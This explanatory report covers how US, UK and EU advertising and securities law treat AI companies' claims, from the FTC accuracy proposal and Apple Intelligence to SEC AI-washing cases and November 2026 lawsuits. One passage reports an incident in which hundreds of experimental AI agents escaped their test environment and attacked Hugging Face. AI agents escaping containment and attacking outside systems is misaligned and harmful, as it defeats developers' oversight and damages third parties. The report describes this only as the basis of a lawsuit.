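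The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the FTC to reconsider orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). That December, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write customer reviews. The same month, President Trump issued an executive order directing the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter what the order called the "truthful outputs of AI models".

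The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal the agency published for comment in July. The FTC argues that a company may deceive users if it secretly steers a model away from the most accurate answer towards some other goal, such as correcting "historical injustices". It cites Colorado's AI law as one that appears to force companies to alter outputs. Both voting commissioners approved the proposal, which does not create new legal obligations by itself.

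Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier cases, which were mostly about what companies claimed their AI could do. Under the proposal, ordinary errors caused by a model's technical limits do not break the law. Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, points out that a company could still be guilty of deception if it overstates how rarely its system makes mistakes. The sales manager would therefore have no complaint about a wrong figure alone, but she might if the company had told her that wrong figures almost never occur.

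In the proposal, the FTC quotes the companies' own marketing to show that users expect accuracy. It reads that marketing as a promise, partly implied, to give the best answer the technology allows. This premise could matter more for advertising than the proposal's main argument, because an agency that finds a factual promise in such general language would struggle to dismiss similar language as puffery in another case.

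Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments* (2026) oppose the proposal on free speech grounds. The three groups argue that individual facts in a model's output can be right or wrong, but that accuracy has no clear meaning for a language model as a whole, just as it has none for a search engine. They also object to the government deciding which answers are accurate. But they accept that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing claims. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) criticises the FTC for not identifying any false advertisement or deceived consumer.

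The FTC has since begun investigating frontier labs, though apparently over safety. In September it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). In October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents (Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). The investigation covers possible deception as well as unfair conduct, but early reports did not identify any particular statement under investigation (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

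### Apple Intelligence and rules outside the FTC

Companies in the United States can also challenge competitors' advertising by complaining to the National Advertising Division (NAD) or by suing for false advertising in federal court. The NAD is an industry body that can start cases itself. Compliance with its decisions is voluntary, but it can refer companies that ignore them to the FTC.

In April 2025, the NAD recommended that Apple change or drop the words "Available Now" in its promotion of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the iPhone and other devices. Apple had put the words above a list of features on its website. Several of those features arrived only in the months after the iPhone 16 went on sale, and a promised new version of the Siri assistant had still not arrived. Apple had explained some of this in footnotes, which the NAD considered too inconspicuous. Apple disagreed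 with part of the decision but agreed to follow the recommendations.

Buyers had already sued Apple in a federal court in California in March 2025, arguing that they had bought new iPhones because of Siri features that did not exist. Buyers in a private suit can win compensation, which the NAD cannot award, but they generally have to show that the advertising cost them money.

Both disputes were simple in one respect, because the only question was whether a feature was available on a given date, not whether Siri was intelligent. If Apple had delivered the new Siri on time and it had answered badly, "Available Now" would still have been true, and unhappy customers would have needed a separate claim about the quality of its answers.

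The UK advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority enforces, allows obvious exaggeration that doesn't materially mislead, but advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also permits ordinary exaggeration, but it prohibits presenting even factually correct information in a way that deceives the average consumer and is likely to change a decision about a purchase. Courts and national authorities can order a company to produce evidence for its factual claims.

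The directive's focus on presentation suits it to advertisements that imply more than they state. But it protects only consumers, and much of the advertising that presents AI as a substitute for thinking is for office software. A separate EU directive covers misleading advertising to businesses, so the sales manager's firm would rely on different rules from a student who buys the same subscription for personal use.

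### Statements to investors

Shareholders have their own legal protection because a false statement can cost them money even if they never use the product. In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. An investor suing over a misleading public statement usually has to show that the company made it knowingly or recklessly. But when a company sells shares to the public, it first files a document called a registration statement, and if that contains a material falsehood, the company can be liable to buyers of those shares even for an honest mistake.

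The first US cases on "AI washing", exaggerating a company's use of AI, involved investment advisers. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with Delphia and Global Predictions, which agreed to pay a total of $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data to make its AI better at predicting successful companies, but it had not. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", which the SEC found to be false.

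A later case dealt more directly with replacing people. Presto Automation, which sold AI that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, had said that its product eliminated human order taking. In January 2025 the SEC found that the vast majority of orders had needed human help. This mattered to investors because a business that needs a person for most orders has much higher costs.

Those companies misdescribed whether or how much they used AI. Frontier labs don't have that problem, and their legal risk lies more in their opinions and forecasts. Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume about the basis for the opinion. If a lab wrote in a registration statement that it believed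 it had reached AGI, investors would probably assume that it had compared its model with people across a wide range of work. The statement could mislead them if the lab had never made that comparison or knew that the model had done badly in it.

US law also protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but this statutory protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic therefore has good reason to describe risks fully in the amended registration statement it filed on 10 November 2026. In one passage, the company warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. The tone of a product launch is very different, but that doesn't show that the launch was dishonest. Lawyers advise companies to list even unlikely risks, so the warning is only weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks such a disaster is.

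The same statements can lead to lawsuits from both buyers and investors. In June 2025, three months after buyers sued Apple, a shareholder also sued, alleging that the company had misled investors about how soon the new Siri would be ready.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two lawsuits against frontier labs in November 2026 are not mainly about what the models can do for their users.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes as deceptive safety claims. The case follows a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges in its introduction that OpenAI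 gave misleading assurances that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in research environments secure enough to contain them.

These are statements about the company's conduct. The attorney general accepts that the models are highly capable, and his argument depends on it, because weak models could not have carried out the attack. The case could still affect advertising if it reaches a judgment. Companies defend words like "robust" and "appropriate" as puffery, and a court may have to decide whether such words become factual claims when they describe specific precautions.

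The other suit, from Public Citizen and three other non-profits, asks a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair conduct as well as deception. The plaintiffs object to five practices, including developing AGI and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*), but none of the five is a misleading statement.

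The plaintiffs accept the companies' warnings about catastrophic risk rather than treating them as a sales pitch. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says of the warnings, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It also quotes Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk, along with the insurance passage from Anthropic's filing. A lab that played down its executives' words in its defense would have to explain why they had said them. The companies can still contest the allegations in both complaints in court.

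### Which claims about thinking the rules reach

These rules work best on claims that include a number, a date or a named profession. A regulator can compare "saves an hour a day" or "robot lawyer" with the evidence. The same is true of the statement on OpenAI's community forum that Astra can do "anything you can do on a computer". OpenAI might call "anything" an exaggeration that nobody takes literally, but even if the statement only means that Astra reliably does most computer tasks, it would still be a factual claim that needs evidence.

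Advertising law and codes mostly don't restrict vague phrases. "Keep thinking" is an instruction, and "thinking partner" has no agreed meaning to test. "Welcome to the AGI era" is an opinion that uses a term experts define in different ways. A menu option called "Thinking" accurately identifies a mode in which the model writes intermediate text, so anyone complaining about it would have to show that customers think the label means something more, for example that the answers need no checking.

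The same applies to advertisements in which office workers hand in reports that nobody has read. The FTC can rely on its own interpretation of an advertisement when the implied claim is clear enough, but a comedy leaves room for argument, and a survey would help to settle it. Researchers could show the film to one group and a version in which the worker reads the report to another, then ask both groups whether the software's reports need checking:

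net effect = share misled by the original − share misled by the altered version

If 35% of the first group and 15% of the second answered that no checking was needed, the film would account for about 20 percentage points. The second group's share is subtracted because some people believe this about AI before they see any advertisement. These figures are invented, but the method is standard in advertising disputes, and a lab could use it before releasing a film.

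Advertising law is least useful for dealing with what AI use does to a person's own abilities. A company that advertises "learn faster" needs evidence that people learn faster, and better marks on work done with the model would not be enough. But a company that advertises only finished reports makes no claim about learning, so failing to mention lost practice is deceptive only if the rest of the advertisement gives a false impression about it. The sales manager could receive the reports she paid for and gradually lose touch with her customers without the company having misled her.
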